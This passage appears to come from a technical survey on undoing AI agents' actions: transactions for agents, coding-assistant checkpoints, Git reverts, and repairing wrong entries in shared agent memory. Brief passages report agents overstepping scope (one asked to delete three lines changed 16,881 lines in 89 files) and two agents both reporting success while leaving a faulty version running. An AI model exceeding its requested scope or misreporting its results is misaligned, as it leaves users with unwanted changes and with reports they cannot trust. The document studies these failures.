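Most of the gain comes from retrying, which the last two methods never do. In a simulated version of the test, agents that retried without waiting for the frontier succeeded in 93 percent of tasks, and agents with the full system in 90 percent. The agents without transactions also faced harsher faults, because they could lose the reply to an action that had already taken effect. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the faults in the other modes only as errors that trigger an abort.

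The frontier matters more for protecting shared data. When two to eight agents updated the same counter, Atomix always produced the right total, and the versions without a frontier never did.

Holding emails also worked. In 600 simulated runs, each meant to send two emails, Atomix sent no emails from transactions that later aborted. The method that restores a snapshot and retries sent 1,351 emails instead of 1,200 because some restored runs sent their emails again.

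### Actions whose results the agent needs

Holding back an action also delays its result. In the Alex Turner run that Wang, Wen and colleagues retell, the agent could not finish until a colleague told it where the code repository was. An outbox like Cordon's would have sent the agent's question only when the task committed, so the agent would have received no answer even if it had written to the right person.

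The conference organiser's agent has a similar problem. It can't tell the guests where to go until it has a confirmed booking for a hall, so the task has to commit partway through. The emails can still wait in the outbox, but the booking needs a compensating action in case the rest of the task fails, which in effect makes the task a short saga.

Some systems don't allow an agent to work on a shadow copy first. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider agents that repair a live Kubernetes cluster, where an agent must apply a change and see how the cluster reacts before deciding what to do next. Their system therefore applies most changes immediately, after preparing a way to reverse each one. It delays only irreversible actions, such as payments, until every agent earlier in a fixed order has committed.

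Transactions can also be made shorter. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) presents a data analysis agent that commits after each round of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. If a round fails validation, the system keeps its changes out of the workspace and its text out of the agent's memory, and the agent tries again. A failure then loses only one round of work. But the validation relies partly on a model's review of the work and on the model's confidence, and if it passes a wrong result, every later round can build on that result.

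Mraz and colleagues leave open whether the right unit is the whole task, a single tool call or something in between. They would rather change the outside services, so that a booking is tentative until the agent confirms it. A hall could then accept a provisional booking and give the agent an address for the emails, and the agent could drop the booking without a fee. But the hall would need a time limit on provisional bookings. Too short a limit would cancel bookings while agents are still working, and too long a limit would keep the hall from other customers.

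### Long transactions hold up other work

Sagas split up long jobs because long transactions block other people, and treating an agent's whole task as one transaction brings back that problem. *Position* (2026) notes that database transactions take microseconds, whereas a model takes seconds to minutes to answer. Agents also read much more than they need, such as an entire code repository to change one function, so an agent that locks everything it reads soon blocks others.

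Lyu and colleagues measured the cost on ten jobs in which agents competed for the same resources:

- With locks that each agent held until it finished, the agents were only 1.04 times as fast as if they had worked one after another. They deadlocked 0.81 times per trial.
- With no locks, but a full restart for any agent whose information had changed, they were slower than working in turn (0.93 times as fast) and used 1.83 times as many tokens.
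- With no coordination, they were fast but passed only 13 percent of trials.

One failure without coordination shows why some control is necessary. Agent A had to replace a faulty version of a program wherever it was running, while agent B had to set up a test copy of one of the affected services. A listed the places where the faulty version was running before the test copy existed, and B copied the service before A had repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the test copy was running the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the test copy would have been running the good version.

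CoAgent tells an agent when something it has read changes, and lets the agent decide whether to repair its work. B would only have to correct the version in its copy. Agents using this method were 1.4 times as fast as agents working in turn, and used 1.15 times the tokens. The method depends on the model's judgement, and in 5 percent of trials a cheap model misjudged whether a change was relevant.

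An action that waits can also go out of date. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that decides to put data into use because they have passed validation. Before the action takes effect, an audit may give the data a new version number, which is harmless, or a new validation may fail, which isn't. Software that only compares version numbers would stop the action in both cases. Rechecking whether the data are valid would be better, but somebody has to specify that condition for each kind of action. The longer an agent's actions wait for the end of the task, the more such checks they need.

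### When a second task has used the result

Holding changes back protects others from an error only until the task commits. During task 1, the conference organiser's agent entered the wrong date for a talk into the shared notes. Cordon would put the change in a shadow copy, find that the agent was allowed to edit the notes and had broken no rule, and move the change into the real file. Atomix would let it through once no earlier work on the notes remained. STRATUS would also let it stand, since a wrong date sets off no alert.

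Task 2 then starts a new transaction and reads the wrong date from the notes like any other committed information. If the agent aborts task 2, it returns to the state at the start of that task, which already includes the wrong date, so retrying the task doesn't remove the error.

The data needed to undo task 1 may also be gone by then. When an agent commits, CoAgent deletes the data it saved for reversing that agent's changes. Even if someone has kept the old notes, restoring only those notes would create the kind of mismatch that DART blocks between subtasks.

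The organiser could keep one transaction open for both tasks, but the booking would still have to go out early, and the caterer's corrected phone number from task 3 might have to wait until the date passed its check. If the organiser noticed the mistake only the next morning, that transaction would also have closed.

A better check at the end of task 1 would catch some errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 72 percent of failed runs, something contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on it. A separate reviewer that compared the notes with the speaker's message might well have spotted the wrong date.

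If an error gets past the check, the organiser needs a provenance record that outlasts the transaction. Cordon keeps its records after a commit. If it also linked reads in one task to writes in an earlier task, it could show which file the booking's date came from. The organiser could then make the corrections in a new transaction that holds back the emails until the hall confirms the new date.

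## Session checkpoints in coding assistants

Coding assistants mostly let the user decide which actions to undo together after something has gone wrong, whereas a transaction requires that decision before the work starts. The assistant saves checkpoints of the user's files at set moments, and the user later picks one to return to. How much this undoes depends on when the assistant saves checkpoints and whose changes they record.

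### A checkpoint at every prompt

Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands in a user's project. According to Anthropic's documentation as of September 2026, the agent saves a checkpoint before every user prompt. It keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

A prompt doesn't always correspond to one task. "Fix the login bug and update the manual" is two tasks in one prompt, so no checkpoint separates them, while a single hard bug may take ten prompts. Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, a guide for developers who build their own agents on the same software, gives an example where a checkpoint does fall between two tasks. The first prompt has the agent *refactor* a file, which means restructuring the code without changing what it does, and the second has it add tests.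 Rewinding to the second prompt removes the tests and keeps the refactoring. The user can't remove only the refactoring this way, because rewinding to the first prompt removes both.

Salesforce's *Checkpoints* describes a coding assistant that saves a checkpoint after every tool use, including commands. Saving more often gives the user more points to return to, but returning to one still removes everything after it.

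Claude Code's checkpoints also leave out several kinds of change:

- They don't track changes that the agent makes by running shell commands.
- They omit most edits by *subagents*, which are further agents that the main agent starts to do part of the job. The exception is a type of subagent that runs in the foreground during the user's turn.
- They normally omit the user's own edits and those of other sessions, unless these touch the same files.
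- A rewind skips files that are links to other files and warns the user. Before version 2.1.216, according to Anthropic, it wrote and deleted through such links.
- They hold only files and the conversation, so a rewind doesn't touch a database, a website or a sent message.

Whether a rewind undoes a change can therefore depend on how the agent made it. A rewind reverses a correction to a setting if the agent used its editing tool, but usually not if it ran a command. A user who wasn't watching closely won't know which method the agent used.

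Restoring a tracked file can also remove too much. Kiro, a coding assistant from Amazon, comes with a warning that restoring a file will erase any changes the user made by hand or with a formatting tool after the snapshot. Waghmare and Sufi saw the same loss when they restored whole text files.

### Restoring the files, the conversation or both

Claude Code's rewind menu has three restore options, and each can leave a different mismatch.

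| Option | Files | Conversation | Possible mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore code and conversation | Tracked edits undone | Cut back | Untracked changes remain, and the agent has no record of them |
| Restore conversation | Unchanged | Cut back | The files contain edits the agent doesn't know it made |
| Restore code | Tracked edits undone | Unchanged | The conversation describes edits that no longer exist |

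Suppose a user asks for a phone number field in a customer database. The agent edits the program with its editing tool, then runs a command that adds a column to the database. The user changes their mind and rewinds.

If the user restores both, the program no longer refers to phone numbers, but the database still has the column. The agent has no record of the column, so it may repeat the command if the user asks for the field again, just as a restored agent may repeat a payment.

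If the user restores only the conversation, the program and the database still match. The agent may write a second version of the field, but it can avoid this by reading the files first.

If the user restores only the code, the agent still has a record of the command, but it may act as if its edits to the program were still there. Users of Google's App Builder describe this problem in the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint in App Builder*. One wrote that after a restore, the AI "thinks all the changes persist", and another needed several tries to realise what was happening. Developers using Anthropic's kit have to plan for the same problem, because its rewind function restores files but not the conversation.

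In most cases, it is probably best to restore both the files and the context, then tell the agent what failed and which changes are still in place. *AgentRewind* also worked best when it restored both and gave the agent a note.

### Two reports from Cursor users

Cursor is a code editor that lets users have several built-in agents open at once. In the thread *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, a user of version 2.0.34, built in October 2025, reported that undoing one agent's changes had also undone those of every other active agent. A staff member called it "a critical regression" and suggested trying version 2.0.40. Nobody had confirmed that the newer version fixed the problem when the thread closed automatically, 22 days after the last reply.

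A user of a March 2026 test build had the opposite problem. They reported in *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* that returning to a checkpoint undid the main agent's edits but left those of its subagents. Cursor staff said this was a known issue. That thread also closed without an announced fix, though Cursor may have fixed either problem without saying so in the threads.

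Until then, staff recommended the user's own workaround, Git's reset command. When reset is used to restore files, it returns them to the last commit, so it also discards any uncommitted work by the user or other agents in the same folder. In the *Cordon* tests, reset did not remove new files.

The October boundary was too wide because it included agents working on unrelated requests. The March boundary was too narrow because it left out subagents that had been working on the request the user wanted to undo. A boundary around each main agent and its subagents would have suited both users.

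Undoing only one agent's edits, as the October user expected, would still fail if the open agents used each other's work. For example, if one agent renames a function and another writes code that calls it by the new name, undoing the first agent's edits would break the second agent's code.

### Separate working copies

Agents can avoid sharing unfinished edits if each works in its own copy of the project. Git supports this with *worktrees*, which are extra folders attached to the same project history. An agent in one worktree doesn't see another agent's edits until someone merges the two sets of changes. Until then, the user can delete an agent's folder to discard all its changes to the files, including those made by its commands and subagents.

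Keeping agents in separate folders works like *Cordon*'s shadow copy and has similar limits. Two agents in separate folders may still use the same database or test server. They may also make incompatible changes without noticing until the merge.

An agent working in its own copy can save a *Git commit* after each self-contained change. A Git commit records a set of file changes and a message describing them. After the merge, a user can undo one commit and keep later ones, which a session checkpoint doesn't allow. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history and for reverting subagents' edits.

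### How Git reverts a commit

The changes in a Git commit form a *patch*, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. To revert the commit, Git applies the inverse patch, which removes the added lines and puts back the removed ones. Git saves the result as a new commit, so both the change and its reversal stay in the history.

Suppose a Git commit raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The inverse patch changes 60 back to 30. If a later commit edited a distant part of the file, Git keeps that edit. But if a later commit raised the limit to 90, the line no longer matches the inverse patch, so Git reports a conflict and leaves the decision to a person, who may want 30, 60 or 90. Changes to neighbouring lines can also cause a conflict.

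A revert can also apply without conflict and still break the program. For example, Git commit A renames a function from `get_price` to `fetch_price` and updates the checkout page that calls it. Commit B then adds an invoice page that calls the function by its new name.

| State of the project | Function's name | Checkout page calls | Invoice page calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A | `get_price` | `get_price` | No page yet |
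| After A | `fetch_price` | `fetch_price` | No page yet |
| After B | `fetch_price` | `fetch_price` | `fetch_price` |
| After reverting A | `get_price` | `get_price` | `fetch_price` |

A and B changed different lines, so Git reports no conflict, but the invoice page now calls a function that doesn't exist. In *DART*'s terms, B read something that A wrote. Git compares lines of text and doesn't record such dependencies.

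In some programming languages, the error would appear as soon as someone tried to build the program. In others, it might not appear until a test opens the invoice page or a customer asks for an invoice. The user can revert B and then A, or keep the invoice page by reverting only A and correcting the name on the page.

### When Git commits are too small

Small Git commits make it easier to undo one change at a time, but some changes only work together. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program looks up its default storage system in a list. One edit replaces "local" with "sqlite" in the list, and another changes the default from "local" to "sqlite". With only one of these edits, the program looks for an entry that isn't there and fails to start, so both belong in the same commit. A change to the logging level in the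 same patch can go in a separate commit.

RucTangle splits an agent's finished patch into Git commits. A language model proposes how to group the changes and what order to apply them in. The software then applies the groups one at a time and checks that the project's tests still load. If they don't, it tries another order, then prompts the model for up to two revisions, and finally merges neighbouring commits until the check passes.

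Jiang and colleagues used RucTangle to split 131 patches written by Claude Opus 4.6 into a median of eight Git commits each, and the code was runnable after every commit. With four other splitting methods, between 21 and 37 percent of the commit histories contained at least one version that couldn't run.

A project can run after every Git commit and still break when one of those commits is reverted. RucTangle checks the project after commit A and again after commits A and B together, and the renaming example passes both checks. Reverting A leaves B without A, a combination that RucTangle doesn't check. To find out whether a commit can be undone alone, someone has to remove it from the finished project and run the program.

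A split history can still help locate the change to undo. Git's *bisect* command finds the commit that introduced a fault by repeatedly testing the version halfway through the remaining history. When Jiang and colleagues gave repair agents RucTangle's history and the result of this search, Qwen3-Coder-Next fixed 31.3 percent of faulty patches without breaking anything else, up from 26.9 percent. Of the five other models they tried, three also improved, DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed level, and GPT-6-Luna did slightly worse.

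### How well agents separate changes

In *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether agents could divide finished work into sensible Git commits. They took 800 runs of consecutive commits, each by a single developer, from ten Python projects. They combined each run into one patch and asked agents to split it again. They then scored how closely each agent's grouping matched the developer's, with 1 for an exact match and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

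GPT-5.4 scored 0.46, GLM-5 0.43, MiniMax-M2.5 0.31, and Kimi K2.5 0.29. Making one Git commit per file scored 0.34. The agents often grouped unrelated edits because they were in the same file, or attached a test to the nearest edit instead of the change it tested. A developer's grouping isn't the only reasonable one, so a low score doesn't always mean a bad split.

Lin and colleagues' second test comes closer to measuring whether parts of the work can be undone separately. For 151 of the runs, they reversed each proposed Git commit on its own in the finished project and reran the tests that the developer had changed. If a split keeps related edits together, a given test should fail only when one particular Git commit is reversed. This held for 92 percent of the failing tests with GPT-5.4's splits, about the same as with the developers' own, and for 78 percent with Kimi's.

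These results are encouraging for GPT-5.4, but a patch left as a single Git commit would pass this test trivially. The test also covers only failures that the developers' tests could detect. And because the agents were tidying up finished work, the results don't show how they divide changes while writing code.

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined *pull requests*, which are sets of changes submitted for a project's maintainers to review and merge. In a sample from early 2025, 39.9 percent of merged pull requests made with Claude Code had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2 percent of human ones. But the most common combinations were tests with a feature, a bug fix or a refactoring. A feature and its tests usually need to be undone together, since removing the feature alone would make its tests fail.

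When an agent mixes refactoring with other work in one Git commit, reverting a faulty feature also undoes the refactoring, which later code may depend on. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) covers 14,998 Git commits by agents in Java projects, 89 percent of them by OpenAI's Codex. Of the refactorings it found, 36.6 percent were in Git commits whose messages gave no sign of refactoring. Mixing may be more common than this, because the study counted words as general as "add" and "fix" as signs of refactoring.

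People also mix refactoring into requested changes, sometimes more often than agents do. In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared about 3,700 patches by agents with 128 by human developers for the same Java problems. The agents added refactoring to the requested change in 21 percent of their patches, and the developers did so in 37 percent of theirs. The agents used older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Patches with added refactoring were less likely to compile. The paper also describes an extreme case from a real project, in which an agent that was asked to remove three lines of unused code changed 16,881 lines in 89 files.

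Agents' Git commits also tend to be larger. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of GitHub projects, the median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines and the median human one added 11. This may be partly because people seem to use agents more for new features and less for routine upkeep.

The number of Git commits per pull request varies by agent. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Copilot and Devin averaged the most, while Codex tended to make fewer than the others. But many projects use a *squash merge*, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one. Users can then revert the whole pull request but can no longer revert part of it with a single command.

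### How often people revert agents' work

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compares how often people revert Git commits by agents and by humans. The revert rate was 1.1 percent for Claude Code, against 1.6 percent for humans, and 0.17 percent for another agent, Aider, against 0.90 percent for humans. OpenHands had a higher rate than humans, at 1.38 percent against 1.03 percent. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that this may be because people often use OpenHands in new projects, where they make more experimental changes.

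A low revert rate doesn't necessarily mean the code was good, because people can also correct a mistake with a new change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5 percent of merged pull requests by agents had a confirmed follow-up fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the human rate. This is compatible with the lower revert rates for Claude Code and Aider, since the two studies counted different things and may have covered largely different agents. Khosravani and Mockus found that Claude Code appears mostly in direct Git commits and Codex mostly in pull requests.

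Teams sometimes revert code as part of a redesign or other maintenance, not to undo a mistake. For this reason, *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) does not use reverts as a main measure of quality.

The method of counting can also affect whether agent code appears to change sooner than human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and used 88 different analyses to compare how soon people changed them. For agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, almost none of the analyses showed the code changing sooner than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed its code changing sooner when every line was treated as independent, but only three did after allowing for lines in the same project changing together.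 A single revert can remove hundreds of lines, and treating them as independent counts that one decision hundreds of times.

Revert rates also don't count cases where a user wanted to revert a Git commit but couldn't do so cleanly. If later code already depends on an agent's change, the user may repair the change by hand instead. That would lower the agent's revert rate and raise its rate of follow-up fixes.

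## Errors in memory shared across sessions

An agent's memory often has no version history like Git's, which usually lets a user find the change that caused a problem. The agent writes notes, reads some of them back in later sessions, and writes new notes based on what it read. If the conference organiser's agent still has the wrong date in memory next month, it may copy that date into a travel plan, and later into a summary of the plan. Rewinding one of those sessions would leave the copies made in the others.

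Deleting only the original note leaves its copies in place, while erasing the whole memory also discards what the agent had right. In August 2026, Wang, Yu and colleagues proposed a method between the two, dependency-guided rollback repair. It removes the wrong memory, traces the work that used it, keeps whatever other evidence supports, and reruns only what the current answer needs.

### Tracing a wrong refund period

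The method starts after somebody has identified the wrong memory. It uses the software's record of the sources each step cited to build a graph of the user's messages, the agent's steps and the agent's memories. The graph links each source to whatever used it.

In one of the paper's cases, a customer asks whether an order has shipped and how long the refund period is. The agent's stored summary correctly gave the refund period as 30 days until an update changed it to 45. The original graph had 21 affected nodes. The simplified version below has six nodes and adds an order lookup.

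| Node | Content | Direct sources | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Old summary | Shipped, 30 days | Not shown | Unaffected |
| 2. Update step | Rewrites the summary | 1 | Run again |
| 3. New summary | Shipped, 45 days | 2 | Deleted |
| 4. Order lookup | Shipped | The shop's system | Unaffected |
| 5. Claim | The order has shipped | 3 and 4 | Kept |
| 6. Answer | Shipped, 45 days | 3 and 5 | Run again |

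The repair takes four steps:

1. The software goes back from the wrong memory, node 3, to the step that wrote it, node 2. From there it follows the links forward and reaches nodes 3, 5 and 6. The lookup took place after the bad update but used nothing from it, so the trace doesn't reach node 4.
2. It checks each claim, plan, answer and memory change it reached for independent support. Node 5 has some, because it also cites the lookup.
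3. It deletes node 3 and marks the unsupported steps as invalid. It then selects the invalid steps that could have affected the latest answer, and adds the step that wrote the wrong memory.
4. It runs nodes 2 and 6 again in their original order, with node 5 as fixed context. The update now writes 30 days, and so does the answer.

The support check in step 2 has a simple definition. Let F be the set of wrong memories and A₀ the set of everything the trace reached. The software keeps a step v if

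some direct source p of v lies outside both F and A₀.

The user's messages don't count as support, because they prompt a step without confirming its content. Nothing inside A₀ counts either, because two contaminated claims could otherwise be used to justify each other.

The check keeps a memory if one good source supports any part of it. If node 5 had read "the order has shipped and the customer has 45 days to return it", the lookup would have been enough to keep the whole sentence, including the wrong return period. The check also accepts as evidence any memory that nobody has reported as wrong.

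Memories that the agent derived from the wrong memory go through a similar check. The software quarantines any that have no independent support and still contain a detail specific to the error, such as a wrong number or date. Quarantined memories stay on file for auditors, but the agent can no longer retrieve them.

The repair covers only the agent's own records, so a refund the agent issued on day 40 would still need a compensating action.

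### More correct answers, but more errors that return

Wang, Yu and colleagues built 150 test cases in shopping, travel and customer support. For each case, they took a correct run and inserted one of four kinds of error: a corrupted value, an out-of-date memory, a memory about another user, or a faulty summary. They kept a case only if the error changed the final answer and affected at least one other step. Every method then started with the wrong memories already identified. The table shows the results with GPT-4o.

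| Repair method | Correct new answer, percent | Error returned, percent of those | Good memories kept, percent | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 40.7 | 19.7 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Delete the memories used in the affected steps | 34.0 | 43.1 | 78.9 | 4.1 |
| Repair the steps, leave the memory alone | 60.7 | 34.1 | 99.7 | 4.7 |
| Have a model write the repair plan | 77.3 | 12.1 | 100 | 9.8 |
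| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3 | 26.6 | 100 | 5.7 |

One shopping case shows why deleting an incorrect memory is often not enough. A corrupted memory listed a product at $88.67 at store C, so the agent recommended store B at $66.95. Correcting the recommendation required a new price comparison, which showed store C at $63.99. Dependency-guided repair reran the comparison, while all the other methods failed this case.

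The "error returned" column comes from a second test. For each case with a correct new answer, the researchers started a fresh agent with only the repaired memory and repeated the user's last question. Dependency-guided repair gave the right answer in 128 cases, but 34 of these failed the second test, leaving 94. The model-written plans gave the right answer in 116 cases, of which 14 failed, leaving 102. In this test, the model-written plans were therefore better for an agent that will keep using its memory, even though they gave fewer correct answers at first.

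### Why the narrower repair lets errors return

Of those 34 failures, 25 involved out-of-date memories. The researchers created these errors by making an update fail. For example, a traveller who used to prefer economy now wants business class, but the memory still holds "economy" and has no entry for "business". Deleting the old entry removes the wrong preference without supplying the right one.

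During the repair, the agent can answer correctly because it can still read what the traveller said earlier in the session, but a fresh agent has only the memory. The method is supposed to rerun the failed update and write the missing entry. However, 78 percent of the repaired out-of-date cases failed when the question came up again, so the rerun probably often left no usable entry. By contrast, none of the repaired cases with corrupted values failed this second test.

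Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers reran nearly every step, including all the memory writes, the share of errors that returned fell from 26.6 to 7.1 percent. This took 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7 and produced slightly fewer correct answers at first (84.0 percent). The narrow repair chooses most of the steps it reruns based on what the latest answer needs, but a future question may depend on other steps.

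Model-written plans can leave errors behind too. In a travel case, a memory about another user led the agent to name Qantas as the airline instead of ANA, and the agent had copied Qantas into a summary of the flight. The model's plan corrected the answer but missed the summary, so the error came back.

The comparison also depends on the model. These counts follow from the percentages that Wang, Yu and colleagues report for three models, again out of 150 cases:

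| Model | Dependency-guided: right at first | Right both times | Model-written plan: right at first | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128 | 94 | 116 | 102 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 110 | 100 | 111 | 99 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99 | 93 | 92 | 74 |

With the two newer models, the narrower repair made corrections last at least as well. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences mean little, but the high rate at which errors returned may be partly due to a weakness of GPT-4o.

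They also adapted 50 tasks from another benchmark, LongMemEval-V2, as a stress test. Most contained two to four corrupted memories that repeated the same mistake. In one, three memories gave a button's label as "Add to Private Task" instead of "Attach to Private Task". The model-written plan deleted all three, but the agent still gave the wrong label. Dependency-guided repair produced a correct answer in 68 percent of the tasks, compared with 54 percent for the method that repairs only the steps and 26 percent for model-written plans. After dependency-guided repair, only 5.9 percent of the corrected errors returned. This fits the earlier result for corrupted values, the only kind of error in this test.

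Neither test provides much evidence about cleaning up derived memories. In the 150 cases, 141 of the 143 derived memories that came up for review had independent support, and the software quarantined none. The support check may have been too lenient. Removing it raised the share of correct answers from 85.3 to 88.0 percent, but also led to 14 percent more model calls and the loss of 1.4 percent of the good memories.

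### A different remedy for each kind of dependent

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, consider memory that several agents share. Suppose a lookup tool returns a wrong result, and one agent records that order 841 is eligible for a refund. A second agent adds this to the customer's profile, and a third pays the refund. When somebody withdraws the original belief, MemTX follows the recorded links to everything derived from it, directly or indirectly, and handles each item according to its type:

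| Dependent item | What MemTX does |
|---|---|
| Another belief | Revokes it permanently |
| A summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it until an agent rebuilds it from the remaining sources |
| A tool action that has a reversal | Records that it needs a compensating action |
| An irreversible tool action | Records it as an effect that has escaped |

A profile usually combines many facts, most of them still correct, which is a good reason to rebuild it instead of discarding it. The entries for tool actions are only records. MemTX doesn't contact the bank, so a person or another program has to carry out the compensation. Like Zhai and colleagues' scheme, MemTX classifies each tool in advance. Li and colleagues admit that this fails for a refund that later becomes final.

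MemTX does not check whether a claim has independent support. In the six-node example, it would revoke the claim that the order has shipped, even though the lookup confirms it, and an agent would have to establish the fact again. This avoids keeping a half-supported claim but discards more good work.

MemTX also tries to limit how far an error can spread. A new memory stays a draft, hidden from other agents, until it passes checks on its evidence, its period of validity, conflicts with other memories, and pending withdrawals of its sources. While certain drafts are unsettled, the system blocks irreversible actions such as refunds.

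Li and colleagues checked the withdrawal procedure by having a program examine 5.5 million states of a reduced version, with up to four memories and three simultaneous transactions. The program found no dependent item that MemTX had failed to deactivate or record. Earlier checks had exposed a bug in which aborting a transaction missed some dependents, and the researchers fixed it.

The researchers then compared MemTX with eight other systems on 90 tasks. Sixty contained a trap, such as a wrong tool result or a late update, and 30 were ordinary tasks that tested whether a system blocked too much. MemTX came first with four of five language models, completing 81 to 96 percent of tasks. With the fifth and strongest model, GPT-5.5, MemTX completed 75.6 percent, while a version of *Cordon* that the researchers had modified to withdraw dependents completed 77.8 percent, a statistical tie.

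The gap was larger on 56 harder tasks that combined several problems. With four of the models, MemTX completed 88 to 93 percent of these tasks, and no other system completed more than 77 percent. With the fifth, Qwen2.5-14B, MemTX completed only 52 percent, which was still the highest rate. In a separate test of 24 refund decisions, MemTX was the only system that never led to a wrong irreversible action with any model. The extended *Cordon* led to one in a quarter of the decisions with GPT-5.5.

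Removing the withdrawal of dependents from MemTX lowered performance on the 90 tasks by about 11 percentage points, so this part clearly helped. But Li and colleagues designed the tasks around the failures that MemTX addresses, and they wrote their own versions of most of the competing systems. The results show that the parts work as intended, though they are weaker evidence of how often an agent in ordinary use would need them.

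### An old version needs a way back

If a mistaken memory replaced a correct one, withdrawing it can leave the agent with neither. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that records a client's budget as $30,000 and later reads that it has risen to $50,000. A week later, the client says that the $50,000 was a mistake. The agent should return to $30,000, but the client hasn't repeated that figure.

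When a new value replaces an old one, Qin and Lu's system keeps the old value and a link recording the replacement. If someone withdraws the current value, the system follows the link and makes the previous value current again. Withdrawing two values in a row restores the value from two steps earlier. The software reads the old value from storage, so the model doesn't need to reconstruct it.

The tests used 140 cases in which a memory recorded an object's location, a mistaken update changed the recorded location, and a later message withdrew the update without naming the original one. The withdrawal came immediately in half the tests and after 32 unrelated events in the other half. The table covers only cases in which the system had accepted the mistaken update.

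| Memory system | Old value still stored, percent | Recovered at once, percent | Recovered after 32 events, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps old values and can restore them | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Overwrites old values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps every note and lets the model work it out | 100 | 97.9 | 92.0 |
| Graphiti/Zep, which marks old values as no longer valid | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Graphiti/Zep is an existing memory system that records the period during which each fact held. It had the right location in every case and never returned to it, because it treated the withdrawal as one more fact and had no operation for making an old value valid again. (After 32 events it had accepted the mistaken update in only 16 cases, so that last figure rests on little evidence.)

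In the third row, a model that could read all the notes usually worked out the answer, which complicates the case for a special operation. Working out the answer became harder as changes accumulated. In a related test without withdrawals, the model found an object's current location every time after one move but only 25 percent of the time after eight. It had retrieved the right notes but couldn't put them in order.

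An operation like this could restore the summary that gives the refund period as 30 days, without another model call. It would not help the traveller who now prefers business class, because no earlier version of the memory records that preference.

The operation also restores only the value. If the agent reserved a $45,000 venue while it believed the budget was $50,000, changing the budget back to $30,000 doesn't flag the reservation. Finding it requires tracing the work that relied on the wrong budget, as in Wang, Yu and colleagues' method.

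Ordinary conversation may not produce the necessary links. Qin and Lu used templated messages and a small language model in the withdrawal test. On more natural chat histories, even a larger model sorted 20,141 facts into 18,050 entries, so most facts had no recorded predecessor. If a running time is filed once under "5K PB" and once under "personal best over 5 km", it becomes two entries, and the system has no record that one replaced the other.

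### How much the memory writer reads

How much to undo depends on how many memories could contain the error, which depends on how much the agent reads when it writes each memory. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) measures this effect as part of work on privacy. When a user asks an agent to forget a message, the paper's system makes that message and everything derived from it unreadable, even in backups.

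When the model writes a memory, the system counts everything in the model's context as a source, including text that may not have affected the memory. If the model read an earlier summary, that summary's sources count too.

A derived memory survives only if the user forgets none of its sources. Suppose it has f source turns, where a turn is one message in the conversation, and the user forgets a random share p of all turns. The chance that all f sources remain is about

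(1 − p)^f.

If 1 percent of turns are forgotten, the chance of retaining all four sources is 0.99⁴, or 96 percent. With 126 sources, it falls to 0.99¹²⁶, or 28 percent.

Ameur and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, write memories of two long conversations in several ways. In one version, the model read a whole session together with the three most similar earlier memories. In the others, it read only a few consecutive turns and no earlier memories. The last column shows scores out of 100 for the word overlap between the answers to 60 questions and the correct answers.

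| What the memory writer reads | Average source turns | Memories erased when 1 percent of turns go, percent | Model calls | Answer score before forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whole session and earlier memories | 126.2 | 64.4 | 38 | 12.9 |
| 16 turns | 11.7 | 12.0 | 70 | 18.2 |
| 8 turns | 7.0 | 7.0 | 116 | 20.7 |
| 4 turns | 3.8 | 3.9 | 214 | 24.1 |
| 2 turns | 2.0 | 2.0 | 409 | 23.5 |

The measured 64.4 percent is lower than the 72 percent the formula gives for 126 sources, partly because some memories had far fewer sources than average. In a test with a larger model and ten conversations, four-turn windows reduced the share erased from 73.0 to 3.8 percent.

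Earlier summaries add to the problem because each brings in all of its own sources. Having the model read the original turns instead isn't enough to solve the problem. In a calculation based on five of the conversations, it reduced the share erased only from 74.8 to 59.7 percent.

The same dependencies would apply to errors. If 1 percent of the turns contained a mistake, about two thirds of the session writer's memories could be affected, compared with about one in 25 of the four-turn writer's. A privacy request requires the system to erase every memory that might reveal the message, but someone repairing an error can check each memory first and keep it if it is correct.

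### What small contexts may cost

Reading less didn't make the answers worse in these tests, but it took 214 shorter model calls instead of 38. Two-turn windows scored slightly below four-turn windows, but with only 60 questions, the difference is too small to draw a conclusion from.

Small windows may have done well partly because the model was weak and lost details when it summarised a whole session. With the larger model, their advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 (31.8 against 27.8). A stronger model might do even better with long sessions.

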